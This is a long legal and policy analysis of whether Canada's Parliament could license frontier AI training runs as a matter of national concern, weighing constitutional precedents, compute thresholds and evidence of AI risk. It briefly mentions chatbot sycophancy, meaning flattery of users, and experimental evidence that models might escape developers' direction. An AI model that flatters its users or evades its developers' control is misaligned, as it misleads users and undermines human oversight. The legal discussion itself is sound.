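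Canada's own agencies have been more definite about cyber attacks. In June 2026 Canada and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier AI was about to strengthen offensive hacking, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026). In October the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, published a *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) on how AI agents are accelerating attacks. Its November alert, *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), warned organisations that attackers were using such tools to find and attack internet-connected systems. On December 5 the Centre published *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026), on future threats to the cryptography that protects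 data.

These assessments would carry weight because the agencies have technical expertise and no commercial interest. Together with the international report, they would probably be enough for the narrow draft to meet the threshold. Karadeglija reported Solomon's statement on December 3 that AI safety and cybersecurity are urgent, but it adds little as proof. Provincial lawyers might even use it against him by asking why a government that sees an urgent danger published a national strategy in June that didn't include a licence.

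### The evidence that licensing training would help

Much of the evidence of danger concerns activities that a training licence would not control. The tools in the November alert include PentAGI, an open-source program that directs existing language models through an attack on a test system. Someone who misuses it does not train a large model, so they would never apply for a licence. Evidence about chatbots has the same limit. Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*, reported that the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown wanted Ottawa to go beyond Bill C-34 and address sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users. A regulator can do that after training, through rules on the service.

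No country has licensed frontier training long enough for anyone to measure the results. Ottawa would therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, which is stronger for some of the three dangers in the narrow draft's purpose clause than for others.

The case for licensing before training is strongest for theft. A thief can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist, so security has to be in place before the run starts, and regulation that begins at release would come too late. For loss of control, the case depends on what developers do with a model inside the company. A licence issued before training would give the regulator access at that stage, but most of the evidence that models might escape their developers' direction comes from experiments. The case is weakest for misuse, since most misuse happens after release and a government could regulate release directly.

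Developers' experience with testing gives Ottawa only part of the evidence it needs. Their tests led them to add safeguards, which suggests that compulsory testing could do some good. But they ran those tests without a licence requiring them, so Ottawa would also need evidence about developers who skip testing or stop when a rival gets ahead. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for research, but this does not prove that the wait prevented any harm.

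A more serious problem is that the largest developers are American and Chinese, and a company refused a licence in Canada could rent chips in another country and sell the finished model to Canadians over the internet. In September, the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI, according to The Canadian Press. A lawyer for a province would ask what a Canadian licence could achieve alone.

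The provinces opposing the carbon Act made a related argument, that one province's emissions were too small to matter, and the majority rejected it because each province's emissions add to the total. That answer fits AI only partly. Cutting emissions at an Alberta plant lowers the total unless another plant makes up the difference, but if a training run moves from Alberta to Texas, the model may be just as dangerous to people in Alberta. Ottawa's best reply would be evidence about facilities in Canada, such as plans for data centres large enough for runs above the threshold, and tests of how well such sites resist theft.

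The government could also develop better evidence before it introduces a bill. In 2016 a joint federal-provincial working group produced findings that the Court relied on five years later. A similar group on frontier training could ask provincial officials and the Canadian AI Safety Institute whether a licence is necessary and what would happen without one. If every province endorsed the group's conclusion, that endorsement would remain on record even if a province later changed government. If the group concluded that release rules were enough, Ottawa would at least learn this before a court reached the same conclusion.

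### What the sceptics would argue

The science on AI is not agreed in the way climate science was in 2021. The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026) described a "heated global debate" in September, and a province could call respected scientists to testify for the other side.

Someone can think AI is powerful and still oppose licensing. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that society can best control AI where people use it. They think limits on who may build powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies and make everyone else less resilient. If they are right, it makes sense to respond to AI-assisted hacking by repairing software faster, and to AI-assisted biology by controlling dangerous materials and laboratories.

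Experimental evidence on biology is also mixed. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5% of those with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, and the group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks. A province would present the trial as evidence that the danger is speculative. Ottawa could answer that the trial used models from mid-2025, which are now more than a year out of date.

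Some advocates of federal regulation make arguments that would weaken the case for a licence. In June 2026 CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, sent a House of Commons committee a brief that it summarised in *Toward a Framework for Rights-Based AI Regulation in Canada* (2026). CIPPIC supports federal AI legislation but opposes a single AI regulator because AI affects so many sectors. It also argues that checks before deployment cannot catch the risks of AI systems that keep learning in power grids and hospitals, and it proposes controls that operate while the systems run. Both points favour regulating AI by use, and much of that regulation is provincial. CIPPIC also complains that companies would struggle with a patchwork of provincial laws, but this would not help Ottawa much, because the 2021 majority held that inefficiency and extra cost from divided jurisdiction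 are clearly insufficient to prove provincial inability.

### How a court would treat the disagreement

The *Anti-Inflation Reference* is the closest constitutional precedent on conflicting expert evidence. The economist Richard Lipsey submitted a study, endorsed by other economists, disputing that inflation was a crisis. The Court upheld the controls anyway, because Parliament needed only a rational basis. The federal government could not count on the same deference under the national-concern branch, where it has to prove its case.

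Cases under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms are a better guide, since governments also carry the burden there when they justify limiting a right. In *Irwin Toy* (1989) the Supreme Court upheld Quebec's ban on advertising aimed at young children and said that judges should not second-guess a legislature's reasonable assessment of conflicting scientific evidence. Later decisions let governments rely on a "reasoned apprehension of harm" where science cannot settle the question. Federal lawyers would use this language for AI, and the majority's acceptance of a serious risk of future harm gives them some basis for doing so.

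They would also have to deal with *RJR-MacDonald* (1995), in which the Court struck down a federal ban on tobacco advertising for violating free expression. Nobody seriously doubted that smoking kills. The government lost largely because it had not shown that a partial ban would fail, and it had refused to disclose its own research on the alternatives. A ruling on free expression does not bind a judge on national concern, but this one shows that a government can prove a grave danger and still fail to justify its remedy. Ottawa should therefore put its own studies of release rules, liability and testing into the record, including those that weaken its case.

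It should also avoid resting the case on human extinction. Asking the judges to decide whether an AI system might one day destroy humanity would make them choose between competing forecasts. Theft of model weights and cyber attacks are easier to prove, and the threshold question does not require an existential threat.

### How the question would reach a court

The federal cabinet could refer the question to the Supreme Court under section 53 of the Supreme Court Act, even before Parliament passed the bill. It did this with its draft securities statute in May 2010, and the Court answered in December 2011. A reference lets the government choose when to ask and change a defective bill before anyone has to obey it. However, the Court would have to decide without evidence of how the licence works in practice.

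A province can refer the question to its own court of appeal. In the carbon case, Ontario's cabinet did so by an order under the Courts of Justice Act, and Saskatchewan used its Constitutional Questions Act. Saskatchewan referred the question before the federal Bill C-74 became law. Provinces can then appeal to the Supreme Court without its permission, so a single province can force a final answer.

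A developer could also sue for a declaration that the law is invalid, or raise the constitution as a defence if the government prosecuted it for training without a licence. The attorneys general would receive notice and could join the case. A trial would take longer than a reference, but lawyers could cross-examine the experts in front of a judge, and an appeal court would normally defer to that judge's findings of fact. A trial might also bring out the developer's internal test results, which governments could not easily obtain otherwise. The developer could ask the judge to suspend the licence requirement during the case, though courts seldom suspend a statute before deciding whether it is valid. A company that does not want to sue could apply to intervene in a reference, as dozens of organisations did in the carbon pricing references.

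### Old evidence and fast-moving facts

The carbon case took almost three years. The dates in the table come from a summary by the Environmental and Resource Law Blog, except for the original hearing dates, which come from Norton Rose Fulbright's *Supreme Court to Hear GGPPA Case*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | Saskatchewan refers the bill to its Court of Appeal |
| June 2018 | The Act becomes law |
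| February 13–14, 2019 | First argument, in Saskatchewan |
| May 2019 to February 2020 | The three courts of appeal give their opinions |
| March 24–25, 2020 | Original dates for the Supreme Court hearing, which the pandemic delayed |
| September 22–23, 2020 | The Supreme Court hears the appeals |
| March 25, 2021 | Judgment |

The physics of greenhouse gases did not change in the 25 months between the first argument and the judgment, but AI would change over a similar period. The Five Eyes agencies warned in June that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

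Better training methods would also undermine the compute threshold. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that rate held, the requirement would fall by a factor of 2^(25/8), or almost nine, in 25 months. A model that needed 10^26 operations at the first hearing would need about 1.1 × 10^25 by the judgment, barely above the lowest threshold that the narrow draft would let cabinet set. Ottawa would be arguing that 10^26-operation runs are dangerous while smaller runs that needed no licence produced equally capable models.

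Governments can ask an appeal court to admit newer evidence, and judges can take notice of facts that nobody could reasonably dispute, but neither route suits a contested technical question. Federal lawyers would do better to prove a trend than to describe particular models. An affidavit showing how models' dangerous abilities have grown with computation, and how often the threshold needs adjusting, will stay accurate longer than one about the best current model. The statute could support that evidence by requiring the regulator to publish a risk assessment every six months. By the time of a Supreme Court hearing, the federal government would have a series of dated findings that were not written for the lawsuit.

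## Learn from the matters courts have accepted and refused

Proving that a problem concerns the whole country only gets a federal statute past the threshold step of the national-concern test. Inflation affected nearly everyone in Canada in the mid-1970s, but the Supreme Court refused to make it a permanent federal subject. The claim failed on what is now the second step, which requires singleness, distinctiveness and indivisibility.

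In 2021 Chief Justice Wagner split this step into two principles. One is provincial inability. The other looks at the matter itself, and lets Parliament claim only a specific, identifiable matter that is qualitatively different from provincial ones, or different in kind. Growth alone does not make a problem different in kind. Every province has potholes, and adding them up does not produce a federal matter. The Chief Justice gave judges three questions to help them decide:

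- Is the matter mainly extraprovincial and international, in its nature and in its effects?
- What do international agreements say about it?
- Would Parliament have a role distinct from the provinces' role, or would it duplicate what they do? A federal law that goes beyond the national side of a problem and regulates the local side too will fail here. The securities bill of 2011 had this defect, because it covered the everyday regulation of brokers and contracts as well as risks to the national financial system.

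Judges in older cases did not ask these questions in this form. Monahan and Shaw, in *The National Concern Branch*, criticise the courts for applying the 1946 alcohol ruling over the next two decades without setting out any criteria for identifying an inherently national matter. The older cases are therefore most useful for their facts and for the boundary each judge thought he could draw.

### What a treaty adds

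When the federal cabinet ratifies a treaty, Canada is bound to the other countries in it, but Canadian law usually stays the same until a legislature changes it. In the *Labour Conventions* case (1937), the Privy Council decided which legislature has the power to do so. Parliament had passed three statutes in 1935, on minimum wages, hours of work and a weekly day of rest, to carry out conventions of the International Labour Organization. Wages and hours in an ordinary business fall under the provincial power over property and civil rights, so Parliament needed another source of power.

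The federal government relied on section 132 of the Constitution Act, 1867, which lets Parliament perform Canada's obligations "as part of the British Empire" under treaties between the Empire and foreign countries. Lord Atkin held that section 132 did not apply because Canada had ratified the labour conventions in its own right. He also rejected the federal argument that working conditions had become a national concern. In his view, Canada's new standing abroad did not enlarge Parliament's powers at home. Otherwise, a federal cabinet could take over any provincial subject by signing an agreement about it with a foreign government.

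The 2021 majority kept this rule. An agreement can help show that a matter is international in character, but Parliament's authority must still come from the ordinary division of powers.

Aviation shows why the difference matters. In 1932 the Privy Council upheld federal control of aviation, chiefly because the Paris Convention of 1919 was an Empire treaty under section 132. Canada withdrew from that convention in 1947 and joined its replacement, the Chicago Convention of 1944, in its own right, so section 132 could no longer support the federal Aeronautics Act. To remain valid, federal control had to be justified by the nature of aviation itself.

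### Aeronautics

*Johannesson v. Rural Municipality of West St Paul*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1951 and which was reported in 1952, arose from a dispute over a riverside airstrip. Konrad Johannesson had flown commercially since 1928 and ran a charter service across northern Manitoba and Saskatchewan. His light planes landed on lakes, on floats in summer and skis in winter, and only Winnipeg had the supplies to repair them. No dock on the Red River there could service a float plane, so mechanics had to take each plane apart and truck it through the city to the main airport.

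Johannesson searched the suburbs and found one site with enough level ground beside a straight stretch of river. Before he completed the purchase, the municipality banned aerodromes from that strip and required a municipal licence for them everywhere else. The municipality acted under a section of Manitoba's Municipal Act that dealt specifically with aerodromes. Manitoba defended the section as ordinary zoning, and its courts agreed.

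All seven Supreme Court judges who heard the appeal ruled against the municipality of West St Paul, in five sets of reasons. Justice Kellock thought flights within a province could not be separated from flights between provinces, or either from the location of airports. Justice Estey pointed out that every flight begins and ends on the ground. Justice Locke imagined Ottawa licensing an airmail route to the north with a terminus at West St Paul, and found it "intolerable" that a rural council could defeat the plan because it disliked the noise. The zoning argument failed because Manitoba's section singled out aerodromes, regardless of the character of the surrounding land.

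The judges disagreed about the role of the Chicago Convention. Chief Justice Rinfret thought that a treaty Canada had signed for itself "comes to the same thing" as an Empire treaty, which is hard to reconcile with *Labour Conventions*. Justice Kerwin used the convention as evidence that air navigation had gone beyond local concern, and the 2021 majority treats international agreements in much the same way.

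Justice Kellock also wrote that once a matter falls under the national-concern branch, provinces have no jurisdiction over it, even where Parliament has passed no law. The 2021 majority left provinces more room, but his statement helps explain why they fight these cases.

The weak point in *Johannesson* is Justice Locke's heavy reliance on the growth of air travel and its value in opening up the north. Monahan and Shaw observe that courts had often rejected federal claims based on an industry's national importance. The judgment did not explain why aviation was different. The indivisibility argument holds up better today, because an aircraft crosses provincial borders in ordinary use and needs one set of rules in the air and on the ground.

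### The national capital region

The National Capital Act gave a federal commission power to plan a mapped region around Ottawa and Hull, on both sides of the Ontario-Quebec border, and to expropriate land there. In the Exchequer Court of Canada's *National Capital Commission v. Munro* (1965), the Commission wanted Harold Munro's land for the Green Belt, a ring of open country around the capital. Munro argued that land-use planning is a provincial responsibility, and at trial the parties also disputed whether Parliament needed an emergency to use the POGG power. The court upheld the expropriation without relying on an emergency.

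The Supreme Court dismissed Munro's appeal unanimously in June 1966. Justice Cartwright found it difficult to suggest a subject that more clearly went beyond local interests than the planned development of the country's seat of government. Monahan and Shaw explain that provinces can act only for provincial purposes, so Ontario and Quebec could not, even together, give the capital a character that suited its national significance.

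Almost nothing about the Green Belt was international, so a matter can be federal without a favourable answer to all three of the 2021 questions. But Parliament's role was plainly distinct. The Act gave it no say over land use in Toronto or Calgary, and no province shared the purpose of the planning, which was to build a national capital.

A year later, in a reference about minerals under the sea off British Columbia, the Court again spoke of a concern of Canada as a whole. It relied partly on the territorial sea being outside every province. Parliament's claim is easiest to make there because no provincial power conflicts with it.

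### Marine pollution

*Crown Zellerbach* was harder because the sea in question lay inside a province. According to InforMEA, a United Nations database on environmental law, a forestry company dumped wood waste into Beaver Cove, British Columbia, whose waters connect with the Pacific through Johnstone Strait. The federal Ocean Dumping Control Act prohibited dumping any substance at sea except under the terms of a permit, and it defined the sea to include Canada's internal waters other than fresh water. The company had a permit for a site in the strait about two nautical miles away, but not for the cove.

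Prosecutors charged the company under the Act, and two British Columbia courts held the prohibition invalid in provincial waters. According to Quimbee's *R. v. Crown Zellerbach*, the company conceded that Parliament could control dumping outside the provinces and could prevent pollution that harmed fisheries within them. It argued that its own dumping took place entirely within British Columbia and did not harm fisheries. Parliament's fisheries power could not support the prohibition, because the Act applied whether or not any fish were at risk.

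Justice Le Dain, writing for four judges, upheld the Act as a law about marine pollution, which he found to be mainly extraprovincial and international in character. A 1972 international convention on dumping at sea supported this finding, although it did not apply to a country's internal waters, such as Beaver Cove. He included internal waters partly because people on a ship cannot see where they end and the territorial sea begins, so a criminal prohibition that depended on that boundary would leave people unsure when they were breaking the law.

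He drew the boundary between salt water and fresh water. The two differ in composition and in how pollutants act in them, so marine pollution raises its own scientific questions. The distinction also gave the federal power "ascertainable and reasonable limits" in its effect on provinces, a phrase InforMEA's summary repeats. Parliament could forbid dumping in a British Columbia inlet but gained no general control over the province's rivers.

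The Supreme Court of Canada decided *Her Majesty the Queen v. Crown Zellerbach Canada Limited* on March 24, 1988, according to its docket. Justices Beetz, Lamer and La Forest dissented. Justice La Forest, who wrote for the three, did not accept that the boundary between salt and fresh water was clear, because it shifts with the depth, the season and the tide. And since rivers and the air carry much of the sea's pollution, a federal power over marine pollution could extend to factories, farms and towns far inland. He would have let Parliament forbid dumping in provincial waters where it could cause pollution beyond them, but the statute covered every substance, including a harmless one that stayed where it fell.

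His objection is more convincing on the facts of Beaver Cove, where nobody proved that the wood waste had spread. The majority answered that a regulator needs a rule it can apply before the dumping, when the effect is still unknown. The 2021 judgment relied on *Crown Zellerbach* throughout, so a government today can define a matter more widely than the proven harm, provided the definition has clear limits.

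### Atomic energy

By 1993 few people doubted that Parliament could regulate nuclear power. *Ontario Hydro v. Ontario (Labour Relations Board)* concerned how far that power extended. A union applied to Ontario's labour board to represent professional staff at the provincial electricity company, and a group of employees objected that federal labour law covered those working at the nuclear stations.

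All seven judges accepted atomic energy as a matter of national concern. Justice La Forest described its production, use and application as mainly extraprovincial and international. Its connection with national defence and the possibility of a catastrophe that crossed borders mattered most. Nuclear fission also gives the matter an unusually clear boundary. Ontario Hydro's dams and coal-fired stations supplied electricity to the same customers as its nuclear plants, but they stayed under provincial law.

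The judges then divided four to three over who could regulate labour relations at the nuclear stations. The majority held that Parliament could, under both national concern and its separate power to declare works to be for the general advantage of Canada. Justice Iacobucci, in dissent, thought the national concern covered the special dangers of nuclear material. In his view, pay and union representation had no necessary connection with those dangers and so remained provincial.

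After courts accept a matter, they must still decide what falls within it. The law firm Langlois reads the 2021 judgment as limiting the federal power to aspects with a sufficient connection to the inherent national concern. That wording is closer to Justice Iacobucci's approach than to the majority's. A court following it today would have to consider more carefully whether the staff's union was part of the nuclear danger.

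### Carbon price floors

The Supreme Court of Canada's majority in the carbon-pricing case answered its three questions fairly quickly. It found that greenhouse gases are a precise category of pollutant, noting that a schedule to the Act names 33 of them and gives each one's global warming potential, a measure of how much it warms the planet. The gases mix in the atmosphere and warm the whole world, wherever they are emitted. The United Nations climate convention and the Paris Agreement confirmed that the problem is international.

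Parliament's role was distinct because the Act dealt only with the price on emissions and the risk that some provinces would set it too low. It left every other way of cutting emissions to the provinces.

Judges who rejected the Act thought this distinction was artificial. In Saskatchewan's Court of Appeal, two dissenting judges objected to using words such as "stringency" to "tease an abstraction out of recognizable matters" that belonged to the provinces. In the Supreme Court, Justice Brown argued that emissions were divisible. Officials can attribute each tonne of carbon dioxide to the province that emitted it, so he thought the provinces could divide the work of reducing emissions among themselves. With pollution at sea, by contrast, it may be hard to tell where the polluted water came from.

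Both sides were right about different facts, since an emission's source is located in a province but its effect is not. The majority gave more weight to the effect, which is consistent with its opening question about a matter's nature and effects. That reasoning alone would go too far, because many ordinary activities have some effect across a border. Limiting the federal matter to a single tool kept it from becoming a power over everything that burns fuel.

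### Inflation

In the *Anti-Inflation Reference* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld Parliament's price and wage controls as a temporary emergency measure, but five of the nine judges rejected the claim that the controls dealt with a national concern. Justice Beetz's reasons on that point, which later courts have followed, are the most influential account of what a federal matter must not be.

In the Anti-Inflation Reference, Justice Beetz found that each subject courts had accepted, including aeronautics, radio and the national capital, had "a degree of unity that made it indivisible". Each was also distinct from provincial matters and coherent enough to stay within definite bounds. He found that inflation lacked these qualities because it was an aggregate of several subjects, many of them provincial, and so pervasive that it had no bounds. A permanent power to contain inflation would extend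 to rents, professional fees, grocery prices and the pay of a province's own teachers.

His reasoning drew on an article that the constitutional scholar W.R. Lederman had published the year before. According to Monahan and Shaw's summary, Lederman argued that governments should hold power over limited and specific subjects. He used culture as an example. Since "everything is cultural", from literature to the Boeing 747, a government with exclusive power over culture would have power over nearly everything. He put pollution, economic growth and the quality of life in the same class. He thought legislators should divide such subjects and let each level of government deal with the parts that belong to it.

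On this approach, the size of a problem can count against the federal government. Ottawa's evidence that inflation affected every transaction in the country would help prove an emergency, but it also showed that the subject had no boundaries.

### The environment and toxic substances

Justice La Forest applied the same reasoning to the environment in *Friends of the Oldman River Society v. Canada* (1992). Alberta was building a dam on the Oldman River, and a citizens' group wanted the federal government to assess its environmental effects. Alberta argued that the federal assessment rules intruded on its authority. Justice La Forest held that the constitution does not assign the environment as a whole to either level of government. The environment includes physical, economic and social conditions, and both levels affect it whenever they use their other powers. The Court still ordered the assessment,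 because the dam came within federal concern by affecting navigable water and fish, which section 91 assigns to Parliament.

Marine pollution is therefore a federal matter, but pollution in general is not. Parliament can use many specific powers to regulate the environment, though each power covers only the part connected to it.

Five years later, the Supreme Court of Canada case *R. v. Hydro-Québec* (1997) raised the question of how specific a matter has to be. Prosecutors alleged that the provincial electricity company had released polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), long-lasting industrial chemicals, into a river in early 1990. A federal order limited such releases to one gram a day. The Canadian Environmental Protection Act, which authorised the order, let ministers list and regulate toxic substances. It defined a substance as any distinguishable kind of organic or inorganic matter, living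 or not. A substance was toxic if it might harm the environment, endanger the environment on which human life depends, or endanger human life or health.

Three Quebec courts ruled against the federal government. The Supreme Court reversed them five to four and upheld the scheme under the criminal law power. The majority found it unnecessary to consider national concern.

The four dissenters did have to consider national concern. Chief Justice Lamer and Justice Iacobucci, with Justices Sopinka and Major, read the Act as the "wholesale regulation by federal agents" of any substance that might harm any part of the environment. They accepted that some chemicals, including PCBs, persist and spread widely, but the Act could also cover substances whose harm stayed in one place. The dissenters saw no line among toxic substances as clear as the one between salt and fresh water. They also noted that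 the Act let Ottawa exempt provinces with equivalent rules, which suggested that provinces could regulate these substances themselves.

The dissent isn't binding, but the majority never rejected this part of it. The majority read the Act more narrowly, as a way to assess many substances and then prohibit certain uses of the few that ministers put on a list. If a court accepted that reading in a national-concern case, the list might provide the limit that the definition lacked. The dissenters gave the list little weight because ministers could keep adding to it. They would have been more likely to accept a statute that named PCBs, or set measurable tests for how long a chemical lasts and how far it travels.

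The decisions, in order of date, come out as follows.

| Matter | Boundary | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour standards (1937) | None beyond the terms of the treaties | Refused | Ratifying a treaty does not move a provincial subject to Parliament |
| Aeronautics (1952) | Flight, with take-off, landing and airports | Accepted | Nobody can practically separate local flying from the rest |
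| National capital region (1966) | A mapped area and a national purpose | Accepted | No province can plan a capital for the whole country |
| Inflation (1976) | None | Refused, though the controls survived as an emergency measure | An aggregate of mostly provincial subjects |
| Marine pollution by dumping (1988) | Salt water, not fresh | Accepted, four to three | Mainly extraprovincial, with its own science and a usable limit |
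| The environment as a whole (1992) | None | Refused | It runs through the powers of both levels |
| Atomic energy (1993) | Nuclear material and facilities | Accepted, with a split over labour relations | Defence and the risk of catastrophe across borders |
| Toxic substances (1997) | A broad definition and an open list | Refused by four dissenters, undecided by the other five | The law could reach purely local harm |
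| Carbon price floors (2021) | Listed gases, and price only | Accepted by seven of the nine judges, with the Act itself upheld six to three | Global effects and a federal role limited to a minimum |

In a case about AI training, federal lawyers would compare the licence to atomic energy, while a province would compare it to the open list of toxic substances.

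## Test whether a general-purpose technology can be a single matter

A team at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society has argued that AI is a national concern without relying on either of those comparisons. In 2023, while a House of Commons committee was studying the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the team criticised the government for basing the bill on criminal law and on international and interprovincial trade. Canadian Lawyer reported that Isaac Gazendam, a lawyer and policy researcher, doubted that criminal law could support a bill that left so much to regulations. Alex Macfarlane, a law student on the team, said that the trade power would limit future rules to those with a rational and functional connection to cross-border trade. The team preferred to base the bill on national concern or a more general form of the trade power.

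Macfarlane argued for national concern on the basis that AI is pervasive and growing fast, so regulating it properly concerns the "nation as a whole". He added that the national-concern branch would give Parliament room to respond as the technology changes.

### Why pervasiveness helps at the threshold and hurts afterwards

AI's widespread use is good evidence on the threshold question of whether it matters to the whole country. Osler's *Finding the balance* (2026) calls AI the fastest-adopted technology in human history, and a judge would need little more evidence to find that it does.

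The judge must next decide whether the matter is specific and has limits, and here the same evidence counts against Ottawa. Gazendam explained the appeal of the general trade power by saying of AI, "It's about everything." A provincial lawyer could quote that line in a national-concern case, because Justice Beetz refused to create a federal power over everything when he considered inflation.

The AI industry's rapid growth does not help Ottawa's case either. The federal Insurance Act of 1910 required insurers to hold a federal licence, and Ottawa defended it partly by pointing to the industry's size. Justice Duff rejected that argument in 1913, and the Privy Council agreed with him in 1916. As the Supreme Court of Canada explained in 2021, he saw that if growth were enough, federal power over the private sector would expand as businesses did. The Privy Council also held that the trade power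 did not let Parliament regulate a particular trade "by a licensing system". An AI bill would also license one industry, so a province would probably cite the insurance case early.

Macfarlane's point about flexibility has the same difficulty. A national concern gives Parliament permanent power over a matter, and courts have tried since the 1890s to stop that power from growing. In 1896 Lord Watson warned that a loosely applied doctrine "would practically destroy the autonomy of the provinces".

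Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics professor who held the Schwartz Reisman chair at the same university, gave Parliament a better starting point. She urged it to pass the bill soon, but also to make it address the "potentially catastrophic risk posed by large models". She was concerned with what the bill should cover, but a law about catastrophic risk from large models also has a much clearer subject than a law about AI. The narrow draft follows that approach, though provinces would still have at least five objections to it.

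### "AI safety" as a collection of provincial matters

A province would start by going through the harms one at a time. Software that screens out qualified job applicants raises an employment law question, a chatbot that misreads a patient's symptoms raises a health question, and a program that marks essays unfairly raises an education question. A lawyer who files invented cases answers to the provincial law society, and a customer whose AI product doesn't work sues for breach of contract. Osler notes that Canada already deals with AI mainly through sector-specific and general laws. Without these subjects, "AI safety" would have very little content, and Justice Beetz saw inflation the same way.

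In *Regulating AI in Canada*, Scassa (2023) identified the same difficulty in the 2022 bill. She listed AI's presence in every sector and the division of powers among the constraints that shaped the bill.

Federal lawyers would do best to concede all of this and identify what remains, which under the narrow draft is theft, misuse and loss of control. Securities law offers a precedent for separating a narrow federal role from a mostly provincial field. After losing in 2011, Ottawa returned with a draft statute limited to risks to the stability of the whole financial system, and left the everyday regulation of trading to the provinces. The Supreme Court approved that draft in 2018 under the trade power. The 2021 majority cited it as an example of a federal role that does not duplicate provincial work.

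Under the 2021 test, courts consider whether the danger is mainly extraprovincial in its nature or effects, and a stolen model can do damage in any province from anywhere. A province could argue that the victims would still be provincial, since a cyber attack might shut down an Ontario hospital and hospitals fall under provincial jurisdiction. But a reactor accident would also fill provincial hospitals, and no judge in 1993 thought that this made nuclear safety a health matter.

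Misuse is the weakest of the three dangers as a ground for national concern. A model trained above the threshold can also help someone forge a reference letter or cheat in an exam, and a court would not treat either as a national concern. The narrow draft's purpose clause excludes such cases by requiring grave harm outside the province where the model is trained. Because of that limit, the comparison with inflation probably fails against the narrow draft, but it succeeds against the broad draft, which sets out to regulate hiring, lending and health care.

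### Whether a number of operations marks a difference in kind

The 2021 majority held that a matter must differ from provincial ones in quality, not just in quantity. The narrow draft's trigger is a quantity, 10^26 operations in a training run. A data centre's chips, code and contracts are the same before and after a run passes that threshold.

Specialists disagree about where the line belongs. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects rival definitions of frontier AI, some based on how a model compares with the best of its time, others on dangerous abilities or training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Three would license or monitor training above a compute threshold of 10^22 operations in one proposal and 10^25 in the other two. The narrow draft's threshold is at least ten times higher than any of these.

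Compute also only roughly predicts what a model can do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports substantial differences in performance among models trained with similar amounts of compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a model can be dangerous in one field but unimpressive in general, for instance because of its training data. A compute threshold will therefore miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones, such as a very large weather-forecasting model.

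Ottawa's answer depends on what the majority meant by quantity. Chief Justice Wagner rejected the idea that a local problem becomes federal by spreading to more places, but he did not say that Parliament may never use a number to identify a danger. Canada's nuclear regulations exempt small quantities of radioactive material from licensing. Those quantities determine which cases the regulator looks at, but they are not the reason nuclear energy is federal. On this view, the compute threshold is a measurable proxy for abilities that could cause grave harm across provincial borders.

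There are good reasons to choose this proxy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute because it is objective and lets a government step in early, while tests for dangerous abilities can miss failures nobody has thought of. A licence required before training also can't depend on test results, because they don't exist yet.

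Research on scaling also gives the proxy some scientific support. *Prescriptive Scaling* describes the link between scale and performance as one of the most robust empirical laws in modern machine learning, and its method estimates the highest performance that developers can realistically reach with a given amount of compute. Compute is therefore a useful indication of what a run could produce, which is what a regulator needs when deciding whom to examine in advance, even though it cannot predict what a particular run will produce.

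*Crown Zellerbach* supports a rule of this kind because the majority accepted a permit requirement that did not depend on proof of harm. But the ocean-dumping statute in that case applied within a physical boundary, the edge of the salt water. No court has accepted a numerical proxy as the boundary of a national concern.

The reply works only if the statute names the danger and uses the compute threshold to find training runs that may pose it. The narrow draft names the danger in its purpose clause, but crossing the threshold is enough to require a licence, so the company training the weather model needs one even if it can show that its model is harmless. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen for models that may be highly capable. An exemption for harmless runs would make the narrow draft's threshold a pre-screen as well.

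### Conditions that reach through to later uses

Every use of a model depends on its training, so a government that controls training could try to control whatever follows. Similarly, a power to license paper mills would seem narrow, but a government could use licence conditions to restrict what the mills' customers print. Provinces would therefore argue that training is a bad choice for a federal matter, even if few companies do it.

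Nuclear medicine suggests that the problem is manageable. Canada's nuclear regulator licenses hospitals that use radioactive material for scans and cancer treatment. The licence deals with radiation, while the province still runs the hospital and regulates its doctors. The labour dispute at Ontario's nuclear stations is a counterexample, but the 2021 requirement of a sufficient connection would make a licence condition about how employers use a model much harder to defend than one about guarding it.

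Current practice also supports the federal government's case. *Beyond Training* finds that every compute-threshold regime it compares attaches duties to training and none to inference, the running of a finished model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that company safety frameworks and compute laws set rules for developers but do little to govern who may later obtain a model's abilities. Federal lawyers could cite both papers as evidence that a training rule can apply only to developers.

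Both papers, though, treat the omission as a gap. *MAIAM* proposes to fill it by giving different groups of users different levels of access. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that if developers produced a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it, because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, and he assumes that governments may one day want to restrain AI development.

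A province would argue that a training licence naturally leads to this. Justice La Forest similarly worried that federal power over marine pollution could extend up the rivers to inland factories. The Chief Justice's 2021 reasons suggest a response, because he relied on limits in the carbon statute that courts could enforce. An AI statute could let licence conditions bind only the licensee and govern only what the licensee does with the model. A condition requiring the developer to police its customers would then be invalid even if the regulator believed it would save lives.

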